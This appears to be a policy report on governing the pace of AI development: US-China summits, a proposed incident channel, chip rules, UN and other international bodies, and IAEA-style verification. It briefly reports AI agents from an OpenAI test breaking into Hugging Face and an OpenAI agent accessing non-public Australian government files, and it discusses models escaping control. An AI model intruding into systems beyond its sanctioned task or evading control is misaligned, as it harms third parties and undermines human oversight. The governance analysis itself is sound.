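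The Chinese government did not describe any guardrails. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The two countries agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole, not specifically for AI. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's Foreign Ministry recorded Trump calling for cooperation on super intelligence without describing any specific safety mechanism.

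A day later Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and then, in the same sentence, to "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the start of an offensive.

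Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander could satisfy the rule by approving a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. It also notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry did not mention limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it.

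Bessent was sitting beside Trump at the start of the meeting, and Xi had already accepted a narrower version of the idea in 2024, so the two presidents quite likely expressed a common view. But the details come from one television interview with an official describing his own side's success, which is weak evidence that China has accepted a new obligation.

| Meeting | Both governments confirm | Only American officials report |
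|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A government dialogue on AI | A "protocol" to keep models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September | A channel for AI incidents | A shared decision to say "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November | A wish to cooperate on AI risks | "Minimum guardrails"; human involvement in military decisions |

### How would an incident channel work?

Neither government has published rules for the channel. After the September summit it was unclear which incidents would justify a message or what each side would have to disclose, Berkowitz noted. Any such channel would still have to work through roughly the following steps:

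1. Someone notices the incident. This will often be a company, and it may be slow. In July, OpenAI's staff took four days to connect the intrusion that Hugging Face had disclosed to their own test.
2. The company tells its government. It may hesitate if it fears penalties or a fall in its share price, so a government that wants early warning needs a law that requires prompt reports.
3. The government decides whether the incident is serious enough to share. The trigger might be harm in the other country, a model that has escaped its developer's control, or an attack that the other side could mistake for a deliberate one. A low threshold would produce many false alarms, and a high one would make warnings late.
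4. A designated office sends the message. It would need to say what happened, which systems were involved, whether the event was still going on, and what the sender was doing about it.
5. The receiver checks that the message is genuine and acts on it. It can warn its own companies, block the attacking computers, repair the software flaw involved, ask for more information or hold back from retaliating. It cannot inspect the foreign laboratory or order it to shut a model down.

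The channel would be most useful when one government might mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose that OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company. Investigators in Beijing who traced the intrusion to American computers might suspect an American intelligence agency. American officials could use the channel to explain quickly that a test had gone wrong and to share details that would help stop the intrusion.

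Beijing might not believe the message, though, because a government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing. Technical records of the test would make the explanation more credible, but they might reveal what the model could do and which software flaws it had found. Washington would have to decide within hours whether to give this information to a rival. If the attack came from a model that someone had downloaded, the two governments might not know whose it was or have anything useful to send.

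### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. The original hotline carried text between teleprinters, which gave leaders time to think and reduced the risk of mistranslation. Some observers have compared the AI channel to a red telephone, which is how people often picture the hotline.

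The hotline agreement specified cable and radio routes but did not list events that required a message, so each leader decided when to use the hotline. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, and the United States sent carrier aircraft towards the ship. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to investigate and were not joining the war. An AI channel would serve a similar purpose, but Johnson knew where he had sent his aircraft, and a president today may not know what a company's AI agents are doing.

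The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 went further by setting rules of conduct. American and Soviet warships had been shadowing and harassing each other, and some had collided. The two governments agreed that their ships would keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side. They also agreed to give notice of dangerous exercises, exchange information about incidents through naval attachés and meet regularly to review how the agreement was working.

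A similar agreement on AI might forbid developers to test models' hacking abilities on computers with any route to the internet, and have engineers meet each year to discuss failures. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing methods could be a start. Compliance would be harder to check than at sea, where a captain can see a foreign ship come too close, because nobody in Beijing can see how well an American laboratory has isolated a test.

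The two Cold War agreements did not limit how many weapons or ships either side could build, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing for about two decades after the hotline opened. A hotline can also go unanswered. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

An incident channel would do even less to control the pace of AI development. A developer can train a more capable model without any accident that would trigger a message. The channel also depends on each government to report its own problems, and a government that broke a promise to slow down would be unlikely to report it. In the game in the first section, cooperation became stable only when each side could catch the other cheating early, and the channel does not make that possible.

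The dialogue might help indirectly. Each side needs some reason to think the other would slow down too, and officials who meet regularly can learn what the other government fears. If both countries also tested models in similar ways, they could later agree more easily on which capabilities were dangerous.

### Where do the two governments stand on slowing down?

Trump rejected a slowdown after the September summit, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. He was also reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. He told NBC that minimum guardrails were a good idea, but on the same day he told the APEC summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He acknowledged at the summit that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful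 management, EconoTimes reported.

These remarks are compatible if Trump wants a few safety measures that the United States and China choose for themselves, without an international body or a limit on development. That would allow the incident channel and perhaps shared testing methods. It would rule out most of what Amodei wants from governments, unless Trump changes his mind, as he partly did about guardrails between September and November.

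Bessent has given the administration's main argument against slowing down. According to AsiaOne, he said American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. A lead might help if stronger American models found and fixed software flaws first, but it would not have helped in July, when the attack came from an American company's own test.

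China's government talks more readily about international rules. Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July, and his government has proposed a world AI organisation. But the Chinese accounts of the Beijing and Shenzhen meetings include no offer to slow down. In May Guo spoke of promoting AI's development as well as improving its governance.

Beijing has an obvious reason to refuse. Chinese developers are some months behind, so an equal pause would preserve the American lead. Amodei's plan for Congress would seem even worse to Beijing because it includes export controls. Chinese leaders might find pacing more acceptable if it applied above a level that only American developers had reached, but American officials would like that version least.

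Xi's demand for human control is compatible with different policies. If researchers cannot control the next generation of models, a government that takes this principle seriously would have to stop developers from building them. But a government that believes its engineers can keep newer models under control could accept the same principle and let development continue without slowing down. Neither Xi nor Trump has said what would count as losing control, or who would decide that it had happened.

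### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Global Times (2026) reported that the new rule restricts remote access, in which Chinese companies rent chips over the internet from data centres in other countries. A ban on shipping chips to China does not prevent such rentals. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get under licence. They had ordered few, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thought China was probably many years behind.

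The rule could have a large effect if Washington enforces it well. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from renting data centres abroad and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, or nearly 40 per cent in total (The Straits Times, *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*). China would probably lose less than that, because companies could evade the rule or use more Chinese chips.

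China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Commerce Ministry said the restrictions violated understandings between the two presidents, and it threatened unspecified countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its suspension of curbs on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers need these materials for chips and military equipment. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said China was showing patience but had "many options".

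Both governments kept talking about AI risk after the rule came out, so disputes over chips do not automatically end the dialogue. But the rule makes an agreement on pace harder in some ways. It slows China without slowing the United States, so Chinese officials have some reason to see American safety proposals as a way to hold their country back. It also encourages China to make its own chips, which would be harder for outsiders to count than chips from Nvidia. On the other hand, Washington could now offer to relax the rule in return for Chinese limits on AI development, though neither government has publicly proposed this.

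In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, attributes the latest curbs to divisions within the Trump administration. She thinks this gives China a reason to deal directly with Trump and sympathetic officials. If she is right, Beijing may also doubt whether an American promise on AI would bind the officials who write the export rules.

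### What does Washington already require of its own companies?

President Trump could not keep a promise to China about the pace of AI unless American developers complied. On 29 September, days after Xi left Washington, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

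The auditors could become useful if the two countries ever agreed on limits, because they would already know the companies' systems. But a company can have good internal controls and still build new models as fast as it likes. Chinese officials would also have little reason to rely on an accord that any signatory could abandon without legal penalty.

The administration has used stronger powers when it wanted to. In mid-2026 it restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which shows that the government can hold back at least some releases without a new law.

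These powers would not be enough for an agreement on pace, because a company can still use an unreleased model internally to build the next one. The administration also acted under few published rules, so an outsider could not easily tell what would trigger a restriction or when it would end. A foreign government would want to know both before accepting similar limits on its own companies.

### The December summit in Miami

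Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time that year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) quotes sources who say the United States cut back the summit's agenda and treated the event as a backdrop for that meeting. Much of the unfinished business is about trade. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (The Straits Times) reports that the two sides still have to settle tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, and that their trade truce expires on 10 January. They could also use the meeting to publish rules for the incident channel or define their minimum guardrails, but by late November neither government had announced plans to do so.

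The talks depend heavily on the two presidents. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem while they were both in charge, but Trump has only about two years left in office. The new Congress could complicate his China policy through hearings and investigations. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told VOA that Beijing would face more uncertainty as a result but was unlikely to change its basic view of the United States. Xi has reason to avoid a quarrel before a Communist Party congress in 2027, where observers expect him to win a fourth term.

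## What can the existing international bodies do?

Existing international bodies can review evidence about AI, compare tests, publish what companies disclose and give governments somewhere to talk, but none can currently make a developer slow down.

| Body | Origin | Members | Powers | Possible use in pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | General Assembly resolution, August 2025 | 40 experts | Reviews research | Shared evidence |
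| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | The same resolution | Open to all 193 UN members | Holds a yearly discussion | A place to prepare agreements |
| International AI Safety Report | Bletchley Park summit, 2023 | More than 100 experts | Reviews research | Shared evidence |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Founding meeting, November 2024 | Government testing bodies from nine countries and the EU at its founding | Runs joint tests | Common tests |
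| AI summits | Host governments' invitations, since 2023 | Vary with each summit | Issue non-binding declarations | Public promises |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | G7, 2023, and OECD, 2025 | Companies that volunteer | Publishes their answers | Standards for disclosure |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Treaty, 2024 | States that ratify it | Sets legal duties for those states | Binding rules, mainly for AI already in use |
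| World AI Cooperation Organization | Agreement, July 2026 | 29 founding countries | Promotes cooperation | Standards among its members |
| UN Security Council | UN Charter, 1945 | 15 countries, five with a veto | Can bind every UN member | Binding rules, if nobody vetoes them |

### Shared evidence

The members of the UN's scientific panel serve for three years in a personal capacity, with support from UN staff. They summarise research for governments each year but do not recommend policies. When the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

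The panel presented its first report in Geneva in July, according to Stokel-Walker's *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the panel published a brief on AI agents in September, which covered the July attack on Hugging Face. According to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026), the panel found that the attack gave no assurance that people could reliably control such agents.

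The brief came out about two months after the attack, which is quick for the UN. But the panel cannot demand a company's records, so it depends on what OpenAI, Hugging Face and outside investigators decide to publish.

Like the UN panel, the International AI Safety Report reviews existing research and does not recommend policies. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 commissioned it, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the staff. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. The two projects overlap a good deal, although the UN panel can claim a mandate from nearly every region of the world.

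Reviews like these could help with pacing by changing what governments believe about the race. If officials in Washington and Beijing both concluded that uncontrolled automated research threatened their own countries, winning the race would look less attractive to them. But they couldn't learn from either review whether a particular developer was breaking a promise. A yearly report also goes out of date quickly, because if the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every four months, as METR found, it grows eightfold between reports.

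### Places to negotiate

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. Stokel-Walker reports that it drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and people from over 1,000 organisations. The next session is due in New York in 2027. The co-chairs summarise what governments say, but the Dialogue does not negotiate treaties.

Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, attended the Geneva session. She told Stokel-Walker that the UN should concentrate on problems countries cannot handle alone, and suggested detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. This would help with pacing, because governments that disagree about how dangerous AI is would at least have the same record of what had gone wrong.

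Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create the panel and the Dialogue, did not expect the companies' calls for a slowdown to change the UN much in the short run. Governments can review the two bodies' mandates only in 2027 or 2028. A country could propose a new General Assembly resolution at any time, but such resolutions do not legally bind governments.

Oweke also complained that companies had asked governments to act together on AI safety but had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" at the UN's discussions. In July, however, the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for communications technology, had launched a commission on AI whose founding members included people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. But its first meeting dealt with trust, access and practical uses of AI, which have little to do with the pace of AI development.

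The AI summits started outside the UN. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Later summits took place in Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. Switzerland plans to host the next one in Geneva in 2027. The summits have no permanent staff, and each host sets its own agenda.

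The Seoul summit came closest to addressing the pace of AI development. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI of China, promised to state the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. This is a conditional pause, but each company set its own level and judged for itself whether a model had reached it. A company that broke the promise would face only criticism.

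The first three summits produced only non-binding pledges, as WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* noted in 2025, and so did the fourth. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration even though it was non-binding. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but it focused more on spreading the benefits of AI than on limiting it. Governments sign declarations more easily when they don't have to restrain their own companies.

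### Common tests

An agreement to stop at some dangerous capability would need a test that gives the same result in different countries. A network of government offices that test AI models is best placed to develop one. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. By then Britain and the United States had dropped the word "safety" from the names of their institutes.

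The network has no laboratory of its own, so its members contribute staff and computers. In early 2025 Singapore's institute led a joint exercise with eight other members to test whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Another AI model graded the answers, and people who spoke the languages checked them.

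The models' safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and the AI grader sometimes disagreed with the human graders. The testers also learned that they needed clearer instructions for the graders and translations that made sense in the local culture. If governments had based a legal limit on this test, a model might have passed in one country and failed in another because of the translation.

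The exercise did not measure the capabilities that matter most for pacing, such as the ability to do AI research or escape from a test. A later exercise tested agents on tasks that included hacking. These abilities are harder to measure, partly because the results depend on the time and tools testers give the model.

The international network of AI safety institutes could do useful work without a new treaty by agreeing on methods, repeating each other's tests and publishing where their results differ. But China is not a member, so its government might not accept even a test that every member trusted. The institutes also generally rely on companies to let them examine unreleased models. Unless the law guaranteed that access, they would probably lose some of it if a bad result could stop a company from training its next model.

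### What companies report

In 2023 the G7, a group of large rich democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which compares policies and sets standards for its mostly wealthy members, turned the code into a questionnaire in February 2025. Companies use it to explain how they identify risks, test and secure their models, govern themselves and label AI-generated content. The OECD published the first answers that April, from 20 organisations including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

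The OECD's questionnaire lets outsiders compare companies' stated practices. It could also help with pacing AI development if the OECD added a few questions, such as when a company last delayed a model or how much of its research AI systems now do. But the OECD cannot make companies answer and does not check whether their answers are true, so a company that was secretly speeding up could leave that out.

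The OECD also runs a public database of AI incidents, which it compiles largely from news reports. The database can reveal patterns across many countries, but it normally includes an incident only after somebody has made it public, so it could not have warned Hugging Face in July.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the European Union, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and its early signatories included Britain, the European Union and the United States. Signing alone does not bind a country to the treaty's duties. The treaty takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members.

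Parties to the convention have to make sure that AI is used in a way that respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban. But the convention largely exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, as well as activities that protect national security. The first exemption covers most of what a pacing agreement would regulate, since a company does its training and automated research before it releases a model.

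The convention makes an exception for tests that could interfere with human rights or democracy. A government might argue that this exception covers a test like OpenAI's in July. Even then, the convention would leave each government to deal with its own companies. The parties would meet to discuss how the treaty was working, but they would have no inspectors or court of their own.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

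China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 (Gokce, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*, 2026). Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The organisation will have its headquarters in Shanghai and aims to promote global governance and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Giving it any power to inspect developers would be a much bigger step than agreeing on those aims.

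The founders include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. The news site Arab48 (2026) also lists Brazil, Cuba, Serbia and Venezuela, and counts ten African and twelve Asian countries. Xi Jinping said the organisation answered a call from the Global South (mainly the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America). KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023.

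The organisation could help its members agree on what to require of the models they buy, and Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to comply. It is poorly suited to enforcing rules on frontier AI, because the United States is not a member and the organisation has no authority over the leading American developers. The US government would be very unlikely to let inspectors from Shanghai into OpenAI. China can restrain its own companies without the organisation, and other governments would want more than a Chinese-led body's assurance that it had done so.

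### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The Security Council has more legal power than any of these bodies, because UN members must carry out its binding decisions, including sanctions. It discussed AI in 2023, 2024 and 2025. France, which held the rotating presidency in September 2026, called the first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation.

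Some governments doubted that the subject belonged there. A European diplomat argued in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN* that it did, because algorithms interacting with each other might one day trigger a war. France also argued that AI was making dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise easier to obtain.

Bengio spoke first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, were to join remotely, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what they wanted:

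- Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
- Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing newly discovered threats.
- Amodei asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests, a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents, and ways for states to assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments.
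- Delangue suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents had done. He also wanted wider use of open-source AI so that a few companies or countries would not control the technology.

Amodei had called for a slowdown eleven days earlier, but none of his three proposals to the Council included a limit on the pace of development. His request for verification came closest, since governments would need verification before they could agree on any limit. The biological weapons ban would be easier to get but might change little, because a 1972 convention already forbids states from making such weapons by any method, and a 2004 Security Council resolution requires every state to prohibit private groups from doing so. A new agreement would add much only if it put duties on AI developers.

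Bengio was the most critical of the companies. He rejected their claim that competition prevents them from slowing down, saying, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can" (Stanciuc 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). OpenAI's pause that summer supports his claim for a single company, but not for the whole industry. His point is therefore a better argument for holding companies responsible for their choices than for relying on them.

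The five permanent members, each of which can veto a binding decision, disagreed about what should follow:

- France wanted common rules and a global system for governing AI within the UN. Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot said that capabilities should not advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the meeting.
- Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not leave the prevention of disasters to technology companies. Britain will put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).
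- The United States opposed both a pause and a global regulator. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that bodies like the Council should help countries share good practice, as reported in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.
- China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. He wanted countries to give development and security equal weight.
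- Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said that states should decide for themselves how to keep AI under human control. He wanted international talks to involve only governments and to proceed by consensus.

France's position is the closest to pacing, but France hosts few of the developers that would have to slow down. Fu did not offer a slowdown, and Russia's demand for consensus would let any country block a rule. RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reported that the meeting produced no international agreement or common limit on pace.

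There was more agreement about incidents. All four invited speakers wanted better reporting, and within days the United States and China announced their own incident channel. Another case came to light on the day of the meeting, when Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and accessed non-public files, according to The Indian Express. Other governments might have learned of it sooner if OpenAI or Australia had been obliged to tell them.

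### Who was left out?

A former chief of staff at the OECD complained in IPS Journal that three of the four invited speakers ran technology companies. Apart from member states' representatives, the Council heard no women and nobody from civil society or the Global South. France could have invited the UN panel's other co-chair, the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The former official also objected that the meeting had ignored AI's effects on jobs, inequality and mental health.

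The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot had also expected to speak, according to *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026). Neither was among the four who briefed the Council. Their absence mattered especially for pacing AI development, because Chinese developers would have to accept any global limit, and the Council heard only from American companies about what developers might accept.

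Some governments had a similar complaint. The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* reports that Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Council that developing countries should not simply receive standards written by others. Repkin said that Africa, Asia and Latin America had too few seats on the Council, and that Western countries might use it to protect their lead in AI. The Russian news agency RAPSI (2026) reports that he wanted to leave AI-assisted hacking and autonomous weapons to specialised UN forums.

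Russia has its own reasons to keep the subject away from the Council, and more speakers would not have changed the American position. But the complaint matters in practice because countries with no say in the rules have less reason to enforce them, and a developer that wanted to avoid a limit could try to build its data centres in one of them. An agreement on pace could start with the few countries that host frontier developers, but it would eventually need many others to cooperate.

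### Why can none of these bodies inspect a company or limit a training run?

An international body has only the powers that governments give it, and no government has given any of these bodies the right to enter an AI company's premises. Creating that right would take a treaty or a binding Security Council decision, and normally national laws requiring companies to admit inspectors. A Council decision would need nine votes and no veto, and the United States, which holds a veto, has already rejected a global regulator.

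The existing bodies also have no rule to enforce. Governments have not agreed on a limit for training compute, which capabilities should trigger a pause, or how long a company should wait between models. An inspector could count the chips in a data centre today but would have no agreed limit to compare the count with.

Staff and secrecy would also be problems. Judging an unfinished model takes a lot of computing power, access to some of the world's most valuable trade secrets, and specialists whom the companies also want to hire. The UN panel and the Safety Report rely mostly on experts with other jobs. Some national institutes have suitable staff, but they work for their own governments, so a rival power may not trust them with its developers' secrets or believe their findings.

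The European Union is a partial exception, though it is a regional body with its own laws. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models sold in Europe, evaluate those models, restrict their sale and fine companies that break the rules. Because American companies want European customers, these powers give the Commission some influence over them. But the powers mostly apply to models on the European market, not ones that a company in Texas keeps for its own research.

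Kratsios told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He was arguing against a global regulator, but the former OECD official in IPS Journal answered that this was a reason to give an international body its own experts and budget. She added that such a body would need suitable members. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, works because it brings together officials who do similar jobs in their own countries. Few countries have an AI ministry, and by her account none of those ministries has the capacity to investigate or punish a company.

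## What do agencies for nuclear, chemical and other technologies show?

Governments have let international inspectors into nuclear plants, chemical factories and missile bases, but not yet into AI companies. The best-known inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries with civilian nuclear plants are not using them to make bombs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss the IAEA as a model, and most of those stress how poorly it fits AI.

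### How does the IAEA check a country?

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. Most power stations need about 3 to 5 per cent, but the centrifuges that make their fuel can also make material for a bomb. Producing this material is the hardest step in building a nuclear weapon, so the IAEA concentrates on tracking it. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) describes how its inspections, known as safeguards, work:

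1. The country declares its nuclear facilities and the material in each one. It has to make the operators, including private companies, keep accounts.
2. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. They count and weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples. Between visits, cameras keep watch and seals show whether anyone has opened a container.
3. If something does not add up, the inspectors ask for an explanation, measure again or request wider access.
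4. If the country does not resolve a serious problem, the IAEA's Board of Governors can find it in breach and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The IAEA's board has 35 member countries, and none has a veto. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), some seats go to countries with advanced nuclear programmes and others to particular regions. If a country breaks the rules, the IAEA itself can do little more than withdraw technical help or suspend the country's membership rights.

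IAEA inspectors aim to detect whether a country has diverted a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly enough for one bomb. The agency sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It aims to detect a diversion of highly enriched uranium within a month (IAEA 2025), and to have at least a 90 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material. Critics quoted by Baker think a bomb might need only an eighth to a half of these amounts.

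Inspectors can reach that goal by checking a random sample of containers. Suppose a store holds 1,000 cans with 1 kg of plutonium in each, and someone empties eight of them. An inspector who checks n cans at random has a probability of about (1 − n/1,000)^8 of missing the theft. Checking about 250 cans lowers that to 10 per cent. If the thief instead takes 100 grams from each of 80 cans, the exponent becomes 80 and fewer than 30 checks are enough, but the inspector has to measure each can much more precisely. The IAEA therefore makes quick checks of many containers and careful measurements of a few.

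The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carried out more than 3,000 inspections and similar activities at over 1,300 sites in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets its regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for verification. Member states froze the total at the 2025 level although the agency has more material to check every year. These sums are small beside the $81.3 billion that Anthropic raised in November, so money alone would probably not stop governments from creating an AI inspectorate.

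### From the Baruch Plan to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan for nuclear weapons to the UN. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

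The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. A 2025 study by Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, concludes that the Soviets rejected the plan because they saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Other historians in Hatz's review also blame the plan's failure on the beginning of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Chinese officials could similarly object that an equal pause in AI would preserve American dominance.

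President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a less ambitious plan in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. Countries would get help with nuclear power and medicine in return for accepting checks that they were not using that help for weapons. Governments approved the IAEA's statute in 1956, and it took effect in 1957. The first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

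This bargain gave countries a reason to let inspectors in, but sharing the technology was risky. India, which never joined the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The IAEA did not inspect that reactor.

Ireland proposed a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 made the negotiations more urgent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could join and keep their weapons, but they had to promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

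Those five countries also hold the vetoes in the Security Council. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls this "structural domination", because countries without the bomb have little control over how the rules are enforced. Some of them also feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear powers eased that fear by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection, according to Baker.

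### What happened in Iraq, North Korea and Iran?

The NPT's original safeguards covered the sites a country declared. Negotiators had assumed that intelligence agencies would find any secret ones, and many governments would not have let inspectors search freely. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had come close to building a bomb, partly in buildings next to those the IAEA had been visiting.

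Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement whose standard text the IAEA approved in 1997. A country that accepts it must declare more, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuges. Inspectors can ask to visit almost any location, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect traces of nuclear material. But each country has to accept the protocol separately, and 47 had not brought it into force by June 2025, according to the IAEA.

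Baker found no known case of a country diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under the NPT's comprehensive safeguards. However, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities that the older safeguards missed. He knew of no country that had built one under an Additional Protocol, but few had tried to get a bomb while under one, so this is weak evidence that the protocol works. Inspectors still depend on intelligence agencies to tell them where to look.

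False declarations can also help inspectors, who can check the details against other evidence. Syria said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as filtering acid. The IAEA cited this discrepancy when it concluded that a building Israel had bombed in 2007 was very likely a secret reactor.

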